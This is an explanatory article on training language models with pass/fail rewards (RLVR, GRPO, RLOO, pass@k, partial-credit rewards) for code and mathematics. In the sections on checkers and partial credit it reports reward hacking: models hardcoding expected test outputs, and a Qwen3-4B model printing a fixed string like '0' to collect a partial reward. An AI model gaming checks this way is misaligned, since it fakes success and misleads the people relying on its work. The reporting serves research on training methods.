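# Training Language Models from Pass/Fail Feedback

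## How a model is trained on pass/fail verdicts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, and a checker runs unit tests on the attempt or compares its final answer with a known one. The training procedure then receives a binary reward, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The problems need tests or known answers, but no worked solutions. Developers apply RLVR mostly to mathematics and programming. They start from a base model, which has already learned to produce text and code from large collections of human writing.

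Much of the research on RLVR deals with the consequences of giving a model only pass/fail feedback. The model can learn nothing from many of its attempts. Some experiments also suggest that the training makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first try but reduces the range of problems it can solve in hundreds of tries, though other researchers dispute this.

### One problem, eight attempts

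HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* by Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021). One problem is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd ones in even positions. Positions count from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12. Codex, the OpenAI model that the paper introduced, passed the tests for this problem on about 17% of its attempts. Suppose a trainer gives a similar model this problem and samples eight attempts.

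The attempts differ because a language model is a probability distribution over responses. It writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software randomly draws one according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Of eight programs generated this way, perhaps three count positions from one, two add up the even numbers, one fails to run because of a syntax error, and two are correct.

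The checker runs each program against the tests and returns 1 for the two that pass and 0 for the six that fail. The training procedure compares each score with the group's average of 0.25, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the passing programs more probable and the failing ones less probable. It discards these attempts, samples new ones for other problems from the adjusted model, and repeats the cycle thousands of times.

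Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the eight attempts at the same problem as measurements of the model's current uncertainty about it. The success probability p is the chance that one attempt by the current model passes, which equals the combined probability of every response that would pass. Two passes in eight attempts give a rough estimate of 0.25 for p. Training aims to raise p, averaged over the training problems.

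### From a verdict to a change in the model

Training software normally uses calculus to work out how a small change in each of a neural network's parameters would alter a score, then moves the parameters in the direction that improves it. A test suite's verdict doesn't provide such a direction, because a program either passes or fails. Policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning methods in which "policy" means the model being trained, can still use these verdicts to improve the model.

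The model gives response y to problem x with probability π(y | x), and the response receives verdict r(y). Then p is the sum of π(y | x) · r(y) over all possible responses. The parameters affect only π, so the slope of p is the sum of r(y) · ∇π(y | x), where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the parameters. Because ∇π = π · ∇log π, this sum equals the average of r(y) · ∇log π(y | x) over responses drawn from the model. A trainer can estimate that average by sampling responses, without knowing how the checker reaches its verdicts.

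With G attempts in the group, and with a number Aᵢ called the advantage in place of the raw reward, the update is:

change in parameters ∝ (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ | x)

The term ∇log π(yᵢ | x) gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make attempt i more probable. Training moves them in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and moves them farther when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

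The simplest advantage is the reward itself. In the example, the six failures would contribute nothing and the two passes would each push with strength 1. The model would still improve over many groups, but the updates would be noisy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that estimates vary more when rewards are 0 or 1 than when they cluster. On an easy problem where seven of eight programs pass, raw rewards would push up all seven at full strength, including any accidental features they shared, and would ignore the one failure.

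Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, a typical reward for the problem. If the baseline is the group's mean reward, the two passes in the first example get +0.75 each and the six failures get −0.25 each. On the easy problem, the seven passes get +0.125 each and the one failure gets −0.875, so the unusual outcome carries the most weight.

Subtracting the baseline does not change the average direction of the update. The probabilities in π sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their slopes sum to zero, and a constant multiplied by ∇log π averages to zero. This holds exactly only if the baseline does not depend on the attempt it is applied to. The group mean does depend on it slightly, since each attempt contributes to the mean. Bay and Yearick prove that this is harmless, because the advantage from subtracting the group mean is (G − 1)/G times the advantage from subtracting the mean of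 the other attempts, or 7/8 here.

The baseline can be computed in several ways. Lambert describes Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network, the value model, to predict the expected reward at every token. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the reward of the program that the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. Of the variants it compared, the one without a baseline lost the most performance, but the loss was larger than it would have been if failing programs had earned zero instead of negative rewards. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) uses the mean reward of earlier attempts, which allows training with one attempt per problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard algorithm in current RLVR, subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

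### One bit after thousands of tokens

Researchers call pass/fail feedback sparse because the model gets only one verdict for a whole attempt. In ordinary pretraining, where the model predicts the next token of an existing text, every token supplies a signal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose attempts could run to 32,768 tokens, and to 65,536 later in training. Each attempt received one verdict on correctness, at its end.

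Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that when attempts run to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning takes in roughly a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, trained for 10,400 steps on 32 questions per step with 16 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt, the whole run supplied about 5.3 million bits. Because reinforcement learning supplies so little information, the company predicted that a tiny set of trainable weights should be enough to hold everything it teaches. In the company's experiments on mathematics problems, training an add-on of about 3 million parameters to a model with 8 billion matched training all the weights.

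A pass/fail verdict provides at most one bit of information per attempt, and it provides a full bit only if pass and fail are equally likely beforehand. If the probability of passing is 0.17, the average is about 0.66 bits. At 0.005 it is below 0.05 bits, because failure is almost certain. The essay *bits per sample* argues that for most of training, each sample in reinforcement learning holds far less information than one in supervised learning.

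The verdict also doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. In the simplest methods, and in GRPO, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) points out that a pivotal deduction therefore gets the same credit as stylistic filler. If a program fails because of one stray space, training discourages all of its tokens, including the correct ones. When a solution takes a wrong turn but recovers and passes, training encourages the wrong turn along with the recovery. Dividing one reward among thousands of tokens is known as credit assignment, and *CreditFilter* (2026) calls it the central open problem of RLVR.

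All the tokens in a program share one verdict, but the resulting errors partly average out. Suppose that some programs for the odd-numbers problem open with a comment that has no bearing on correctness. The comment will appear at about the same rate among passes and failures, so over many groups the pushes for and against it cancel. Starting the count at zero will appear more often among the passes, so the pushes for it accumulate. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) expresses this mathematically. When only the final outcome is rewarded, the expected GRPO update credits each token, up to a rescaling, by how much that token raised the chance of success. A single group of eight gives only a noisy estimate of this expected update, and the noise grows with the number of tokens that share the verdict.

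### Checkers and learned reward models

The older method of reinforcement learning for language models uses human preferences. People compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and use its score for a new response as the reward. This method works even when no test can check the response, as with a letter of condolence. The reward model can also rank two failed attempts, whereas a pass/fail checker gives both a 0.

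A reward model's score is only a prediction, so a language model trained heavily on it can drift towards responses that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* gives it as one reason for not using neural reward models to train on reasoning problems, along with the extra resources needed to retrain them. DeepSeek did use them for general requests. It trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, judged by another language model instead of people, and used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer exposure risked reward hacking. A checker reduces the opportunity for reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, since a wrong program can still pass a thin set of tests.

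### Measuring success over several attempts

Training can improve how often a model solves a problem and how many problems it can solve at all. Pass@k distinguishes the two. It is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts passes, averaged over problems. For a single problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one attempt passes.

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average pass@1 over these three is 0.36. With 100 attempts, Codex is practically certain to solve the first two and has a 0.39 chance of solving the third, so the average pass@100 is about 0.80. Almost all of the increase comes from the two problems that the model usually fails.

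In practice p is unknown. An evaluator could draw k attempts and see whether any passes, but that yields a bare yes or no for each problem and varies a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c attempts that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. Take the eight attempts with two passes again. For k = 1 the estimate is 2/8, or 0.25. For k = 2 there are 28 possible pairs, 15 of which consist of two failures, so the estimate is 13/28, about 0.46. For k = 4 there are 70 selections, again 15 without a pass, and the estimate is 55/70, about 0.79.

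The formula with binomial coefficients is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Putting the observed rate of 0.25 into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 0.68 for k = 4. This simpler estimate amounts to drawing from the eight attempts with replacement, so one failure can count several times, and it is too low on average. Chen and colleagues used the binomial formula with n = 200 for values of k up to 100.

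Results depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which makes the model's choices more varied as it rises. One of the smaller Codex models scored best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. Two models compared at the same temperature may therefore not both be at their best.

Pass@k also counts a problem as solved whether or not a user could tell which attempt succeeded. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct functions, produced a working program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When the evaluators instead chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the one with the highest average log-probability under the model, it was correct for 44.5%. A high pass@k therefore shows what a model can produce, but a user without tests will see less of it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use pass@k for this purpose in *Does Reinforcement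 Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They warn that in mathematics, a model given many attempts may reach the right final number through faulty reasoning, whereas guesswork almost never produces a program that passes a full set of unit tests.

### From CodeRL to common use

Training on test outcomes began to take its current form in code generation. In July 2022, Le and colleagues at Salesforce trained a model of 770 million parameters on programs it had sampled itself, using four levels of reward based on unit test results. They judged a single final reward too coarse, so they added a critic, a second network that estimated the likely test outcome at each token. On APPS, a benchmark of problems from coding websites, the model reached a pass@1 of 2.69% and a pass@1000 of 20.98%. In *RLTF*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) criticized earlier systems for learning from programs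 collected in advance and for giving a whole program one reward even if only part of it contained the bug. Their system generated new programs throughout training and, when the error message named a line, penalized that line in addition to the whole program.

*DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) introduced GRPO. PPO's value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO removes the need for it by using the average reward of a group of attempts at the same question, 64 in this paper. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO is now the algorithm most closely associated with pass/fail verdicts, but in this paper its rewards came from a learned reward model.

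The combination became prominent in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned through GRPO from automatic checks of correctness, plus a reward for separating its reasoning from its answer. It saw no worked solutions at this stage. Its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer during training.

Within months, Yue and colleagues could use publicly released RLVR models for mathematics and code. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and the success of DeepSeek-R1. According to *CreditFilter*, the GRPO family has since largely replaced methods that estimate a separate advantage for each token. Some trainers have also simplified the reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correctness, arguing that a formatting reward can hinder exploration.

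## How test results are reduced to one bit

A pass/fail verdict on a program summarizes many test results. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the average number of tests per problem ranged from 51 to 100 across five public collections of programming problems. The checker normally reports only whether the program passed every test. Some trainers instead reward a program for each test it passes, so a nearly correct program gets a higher reward than one that doesn't run. The evidence on whether this produces a better model is mixed.

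### From a response to a verdict

The checker first has to find the program, because the response usually also contains the model's reasoning. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tell the model to put its final program in a marked code block, and the checker copies only that block.

It then runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the system. The sandbox limits running time and memory, because a generated program may loop forever or use up the machine's memory. Li and colleagues allow three times the running time of a known correct solution, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. Liu and colleagues found that they needed isolation when some generated programs caused segmentation faults, memory errors that Python's usual error handling cannot catch. Each fault left the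 main program stuck, until the researchers moved the tests into separate processes.

For each test, the checker gives the program an input and compares its output with the expected one. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records the result as one of six verdicts used in programming contests: accepted, wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded, compile error or runtime error. Running the tests takes a lot of computing. *MiMo* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes checking thousands of problems in each round of training, some with hundreds of tests. Xiaomi ran the tests in parallel on dedicated servers to keep the expensive processors that train the model from sitting idle.

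Finally, the checker combines the results with a logical AND. Let sₖ be 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it doesn't. With K tests,

binary reward = s₁ · s₂ · … · s_K

A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the checker can stop at the first failed test.

Five of the six contest verdicts therefore become 0. A program scores 0 if it crashes on every input, runs out of time, or passes 49 tests out of 50. In the group of eight attempts at the odd-numbers problem, the three programs that counted positions from one needed only a small correction to pass, but they scored the same as the program with a syntax error.

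A test suite can pass wrong programs and reject correct ones, and *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports such flaws in public datasets. Models can exploit weak tests, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the program when the prompt includes the tests.

A mathematics checker looks only at the final answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use one that tests whether the model's boxed answer equals the known answer as a number or a fraction. A checker that only compared the text would reject 12/36 when the known answer is 1/3. Checkers with fixed rules still reject many correct answers because of their format or wording. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the responses that such a checker had marked wrong were correct. The debate over partial credit is mostly about code because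 a single final answer has no natural partial score and, as Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *RL Grokking Recipe*, grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical solution is expensive.

### Rewarding part of a solution

The simplest way to keep more of the test results is to reward the share of tests that a program passes:

pass-rate reward = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

When the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a program that passes 49 out of 50 earns 0.98. A correct program that fails one flawed test therefore loses only 0.02 instead of the entire reward. This pass rate describes a single program, while the success probability p describes the model.

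Suppose the odd-numbers problem has four tests: [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12, [1, 1] should give 1, [2, 4] should give 0, and [0] should give 0. The three programs that count positions from one fail only the first test, so each scores 0.75. The two programs that add up even numbers pass only the last test, so each scores 0.25. The program with the syntax error scores 0, and the two correct programs each score 1.

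The mean reward of the group is now about 0.59 instead of 0.25. After the trainer subtracts this mean, the correct programs have an advantage of +0.41, the ones that count from one +0.16, the ones that add even numbers −0.34, and the one with the syntax error −0.59. Training will raise the probability of programs that count from one, although they are wrong. This may help if such programs lead the model towards correct ones, but it may also reinforce the mistake.

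Liu and colleagues had already used a graded reward in RLTF. They sorted programs into three categories. A program that passed every test earned 1.0, one that ran but failed a test earned −0.3, and one that stopped with an error other than a syntax error earned −0.6. They then added a reward based on the share of tests passed:

−0.3 + 1.3 × (tests passed / all tests)

RLTF added a penalty for the faulty line when a program failed with an error such as an undefined name or an out-of-range index. A timeout or runaway recursion counted against the whole program instead. The researchers imposed no additional penalty for bad indentation because they could not reliably locate its cause.

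The gains on the APPS benchmark were small. Supervised training alone gave a pass@1 of 1.30%. The three categories raised this to 1.37%, the penalties for particular errors to 1.41%, and the reward for the share of tests passed to 1.45%. In a separate analysis of a larger model, RLTF reduced the proportion of programs that stopped with an error but increased the proportion that ran and failed a test. Fixing a crash often exposed a mistake in the program's logic, which was harder to fix.

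Some later designs reward even earlier stages. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program a total of 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints any output. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A program that prints the same fixed word whatever the problem therefore earns 0.6.

*Agnostics* (2025) shows that a model can learn to exploit a much smaller reward. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua, and gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran normally but produced wrong output. During training, this partial reward grew faster than the reward for full solutions. The model often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that only printed a fixed string such as "0". It ended up solving fewer problems than a model rewarded only for passing every test.

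### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues tested whether the pass-rate reward improves the final model with everything else unchanged. They used three models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each with GRPO, once using the binary reward and once using the pass-rate reward. For the DeepSeek model, they repeated the comparison with RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts and does not divide by the standard deviation.

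Every run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. The 3,521 training problems came from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, two collections of contest-style programming problems. For the final evaluation, the researchers used 403 newer problems from the same collections and again sampled 16 attempts per problem. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass-rate |
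|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

On pass@1, the pass-rate reward gained at most 0.3 points and lost as many as 2.2. On pass@16, it scored 1.7 to 2.3 points lower in all four comparisons.

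A gap of two points is only about eight problems out of 403. Li and colleagues compared the two GRPO versions of the DeepSeek model problem by problem. Both solved 216 problems within 16 attempts, and both failed 164. Of the other 23, the version trained with the binary reward solved 15 and the version trained with the pass-rate reward solved 8. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The pass-rate reward scored lower on pass@16 in all four comparisons, which makes a real disadvantage more plausible, but the experiment provides stronger evidence that this reward brought no lasting benefit.

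The two versions also had the same result on 97% of the training problems, with 2,650 solved by both and 774 by neither. The extra feedback did not let the model solve a new set of problems.

Under GRPO, pass@1 rose faster at first with the pass-rate reward than with the binary reward, but the binary reward later caught up. This early lead was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages of partly correct programs when full passes are rare.

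They also tried two refinements with the DeepSeek model and GRPO. The first gave harder tests more weight, estimating difficulty from programs written by three models, and reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The second used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% on pass@1 and 57.8% on pass@16, almost exactly the same as using the binary reward throughout.

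### Why a higher pass rate can point the wrong way

Li and colleagues found that many programs passed some tests but not all, so the pass-rate reward gave the model more detailed feedback than a pass/fail reward would. Among groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the attempts in those groups scored between 0 and 1. They then examined which direction this feedback pushed the model.

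They selected 392 problems on which none of the 16 attempts by an early version of the model passed every test. For each problem, they got a correct program from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then made one small update using the pass-rate rewards and measured whether the model had become more likely to write that program. With a binary reward, the update would have been zero because every attempt had failed. With the pass-rate reward, the correct program's probability barely changed. When they added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, the update clearly raised that probability.

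The combined effect was so weak because the updates from single attempts largely cancelled out within a group, with some moving the model towards the correct program and others moving it away. This measurement tracks only one correct program per problem, so it would miss an update that made a different correct program more likely.

One problem asks for a table in which each entry is the product of all the other numbers in a grid, modulo 12,345. A program that relied on dividing very large integers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program had a logical error and passed fewer tests, but Li and colleagues judged it closer to a proper solution. The first program still received a higher pass-rate reward, although fixing it would have required a new method.

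To find out how common this was, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. It labelled some as close to correct and others as based on an unhelpful approach, such as a different core algorithm or a method that was too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had attempts of both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best-scoring program with an unhelpful approach passed more tests than the best-scoring program that was close to correct. The pass rate therefore made many errors, though it usually ranked these two programs correctly or equally.

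Li and colleagues also found that in 57.4% of the 392 groups, an unhelpful program received a positive advantage while a nearly correct one received a negative advantage. When they replaced DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-5.4 as the judge, this figure fell to between 22% and 27%, depending on the instructions. The share of problems on which an unhelpful program scored highest varied less, from 29% to 37% across all the judges and instructions they tried.

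Wang and colleagues identify another problem, caused by the makeup of the test suites. They examined TACO, a large dataset of programming problems, using programs written by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B before training. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were so easy that over 80% of the programs passed each one. A program can score above its group's average by passing a few more of these easy tests, while passing the one difficult test in a suite of 50 adds only 0.02 to its score.

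In their experiments, the model could revise its program up to three times after seeing the test results. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, training with the plain pass-rate reward gave a pass@1 of 29.41%, compared with 31.61% for the binary reward. On four other benchmarks, the difference ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.5. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that more detailed feedback is not enough.

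Wang and colleagues got better results by changing the weights of the tests. They reduced a test's weight if many others in the suite were about equally difficult, and raised it if few programs passed the test. They also kept a separate binary reward for passing the whole suite. The model scored 40.44% on the Codeforces problems with both rewards and 37.62% without the binary one. The benefit was much smaller when the model had only one try at each problem, a setting closer to the one Li and colleagues studied. There, the average gain over the binary reward was 1.26 points across six benchmarks.

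### Where partial credit has helped

Xiaomi gave partial credit because a model may never earn a binary reward on a difficult problem. *MiMo* describes a scheme based on the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for solving parts of a problem. Xiaomi sorted the tests into difficulty levels by how often programs from several models passed them. In the strict version, a program earns the points for a level only if it passes every test at that level and at all easier levels. In the soft version, the points for a level are split equally among its tests, and a program earns the points for each test it passes.

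Xiaomi's report gives little information about how much this scheme contributed. Li and colleagues point out that it evaluates the reward only briefly, as one part of a larger training recipe. They imitated the scheme with a reweighted reward and saw no improvement, but Xiaomi hadn't published all the details needed to reproduce the original.

In *Klear-Reasoner*, a model trained with the pass-rate reward scored 61.0% on LiveCodeBench, against 59.2% for a model that earned a positive reward only when it passed every test. The paper also found that the pass-rate reward varied less between attempts, which made training steadier. Both runs started from an early version of the model and lasted only 100 steps. Li and colleagues saw an early lead that later disappeared, so this result may reflect faster learning rather than a better final model.

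The strongest result for partial credit comes from puzzles that a model initially could not solve. Sun and colleagues adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles in it, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program must recognize tapes that contain a particular sequence of colors. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in this family, even with 128 attempts at each.

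Training with the binary reward made no progress because no attempt ever passed. With the pass-rate reward, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Sun and colleagues then used the pass-rate reward as a warm-up before switching to the binary reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still passed less than 1% of the time. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

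Li and colleagues' two-stage training used the same order of rewards without any such effect, but their models could already write some successful programs, so the binary reward had something to reinforce from the beginning. According to *MiMo*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B passes 37.6% of a set of LiveCodeBench problems on the first attempt without further training. Sun and colleagues' puzzles also share a strategy, so a model that finds it on one puzzle can use it on the others. A varied collection of contest problems offers fewer chances to reuse a strategy.

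Partial credit is also used for longer programming tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training on 1,700 tasks in which a model works in a code repository or a command-line terminal. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25. The reason is again that a group of attempts with identical binary rewards provides no signal. Li and colleagues tested only Python contest problems, so their results don't show which reward works better for these tasks.

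## How a group of verdicts changes the model

GRPO turns the verdicts on a problem into advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Researchers accept the subtraction but disagree about the division, because it changes how much weight training gives to very easy and very hard problems.

### The GRPO advantage

For an attempt i with reward rᵢ, GRPO computes

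Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

With binary rewards, if k of the G attempts pass, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. The standard deviation is zero when all attempts get the same verdict and highest, at 0.5, when half of them pass.

Two of the eight programs for the odd-numbers problem passed, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one program had passed, it would get +2.65 and each of the seven failing programs would get −0.38. With four passes, the advantages are +1 and −1. With seven passes, each pass gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

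In a group of G verdicts with k passes, each pass gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(G − k)). When all verdicts agree, the standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. The version Li and colleagues used adds a small constant to the standard deviation, so every advantage is zero and the group leaves the model unchanged.

### From advantages to an update

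The update from one group is (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ | x). Bay and Yearick show that this sum has a much simpler form when rewards are binary. Let sᵢ be ∇log π(yᵢ | x), the score vector of attempt i, which has one number for each model parameter. Let s̄₊ be the mean score vector of the passing attempts and s̄₋ that of the failing ones.

All k passes have the same advantage, so together they contribute

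k · √((G − k)/k) · s̄₊ = √(k(G − k)) · s̄₊

The G − k failures contribute

−(G − k) · √(k/(G − k)) · s̄₋ = −√(k(G − k)) · s̄₋

Adding the two and dividing by G gives

update = [√(k(G − k)) / G] · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

The difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ sets the direction of the update. Features equally common in passing and failing programs cancel, while those more common in passing programs remain.

The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. For eight attempts, it is 0.33 with one pass, 0.43 with two, 0.48 with three and 0.50 with four, then falls back through the same values to 0.33 with seven. The update is proportional to the standard deviation even though GRPO divides by it, because the factor would otherwise be the standard deviation squared.

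Bay and Yearick call the standard deviation the length of the update. This is exact in the simplest case they analyze, where each problem has its own single parameter and s̄₊ − s̄₋ always equals 1. In a language model, the length of s̄₊ − s̄₋ also varies, so an evenly split group doesn't necessarily produce the largest update. The update's direction is also less reliable in a lopsided group. If only one of eight programs passes, s̄₊ is that program's score vector, so it also reflects the program's accidental features.

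The identity describes an on-policy update, in which the attempts come from the same version of the model that the update changes. Trainers often sample a large batch of attempts and use it for several updates. After the first update, the model assigns different probabilities to the old attempts. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It also clips the ratio, so that once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, the objective no longer rewards moving the attempt's probability further in the same direction. The identity does not account for the ratio or the clipping.

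The identity also leaves out the KL penalty, which many RLVR trainers have dropped. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that the penalty is appropriate when training with a learned reward model, because such a model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on. A checker with fixed rules doesn't have this limitation. When Li and colleagues compared binary and pass-rate rewards, they used each batch for exactly one update and applied no KL penalty, so the identity's main assumptions held.

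### Three ways to compute the advantage

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) builds on REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, and compares each reward with the mean of the other rewards in the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
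|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of attempt i | rᵢ − mean of the other rewards | rᵢ − group mean | (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation |
| Pass and fail, for two passes in eight | +0.86 and −0.29 | +0.75 and −0.25 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
| Factor multiplying s̄₊ − s̄₋ | k(G − k) / (G(G − 1)) | k(G − k) / G² | √(k(G − k)) / G |
| Objective with large groups | p | p | 2 arcsin(√p) |

RLOO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a constant factor, since Dr. GRPO's advantages are (G − 1)/G times RLOO's for any set of verdicts. A trainer can cancel this difference by raising Dr. GRPO's learning rate, which scales all updates. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes from group to group, so no single learning rate can cancel the effect.

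### How the division changes the objective

To see what each method maximizes, suppose that the group is very large, so that the share of passes k/G is almost exactly p. The average of r · ∇log π over all attempts is ∇p, the slope of the success probability. Only passing attempts contribute to that average, and they make up a share p of the total, so the mean score vector of the passes is ∇p / p. The score vectors of all attempts average to zero, which makes the mean for the failures −∇p / (1 − p). The difference between the two is

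s̄₊ − s̄₋ = ∇p / (p(1 − p))

Without the division, the factor in front is p(1 − p). It cancels the denominator and leaves ∇p, so RLOO and Dr. GRPO raise the success probability itself. With the division, the factor is √(p(1 − p)), and the update becomes ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p). *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) concludes that GRPO is in effect RLOO applied to this transformed success probability.

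Both objectives are highest when the model always solves every problem, but they weight progress towards that point differently. Under the arcsine objective, a small increase in p counts in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5, about 4.6 at 0.05 or 0.95, and about 10 at 0.01 or 0.99. Raising one problem from 0.01 to 0.02 adds roughly as much to the arcsine objective as raising another from 0.50 to 0.54, although the second change adds four times as much to average pass@1. Raising a problem from 0.98 to 0.99 adds the same amount as raising one from 0.01 to 0.02, so the arcsine objective favors nearly solved problems as much as rarely solved ones, unlike the pass@k objectives that a later section describes.

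In Bay and Yearick's one-parameter case, GRPO still makes its largest updates on problems of medium difficulty, because ∇p equals p(1 − p), which makes p hard to move when it is near 0 or 1. The division reduces the margin. A problem at 0.5 gets an update 5.3 times as large as a problem at 0.05 without the division, and 2.3 times as large with it.

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with records of how often Meta's Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They counted a problem as extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. In the large-group limit, these problems account for 13.9% of the total size of the updates without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were much closer, at 14.3% and 17.0%, partly because small groups on extreme problems often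 have all passes or all fails.

Small groups also limit how much dividing by the standard deviation can favor lopsided groups. If a group of eight contains both verdicts, its standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division multiplies the advantages by between 2 and 3. The multiplier for a lopsided group is therefore at most 1.5 times the multiplier for an evenly split one. In a group of 64, the largest multiplier is about 8, or 4 times the multiplier for an even split.

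### The objection to GRPO's weighting

Liu, Chen and colleagues call the extra weight on extreme problems a "question-level difficulty bias". The update they derive from the goal of maximizing average reward doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation is common in reinforcement learning, but trainers usually compute it across the whole batch, so every problem has the same divisor and the problems' relative weights don't change.

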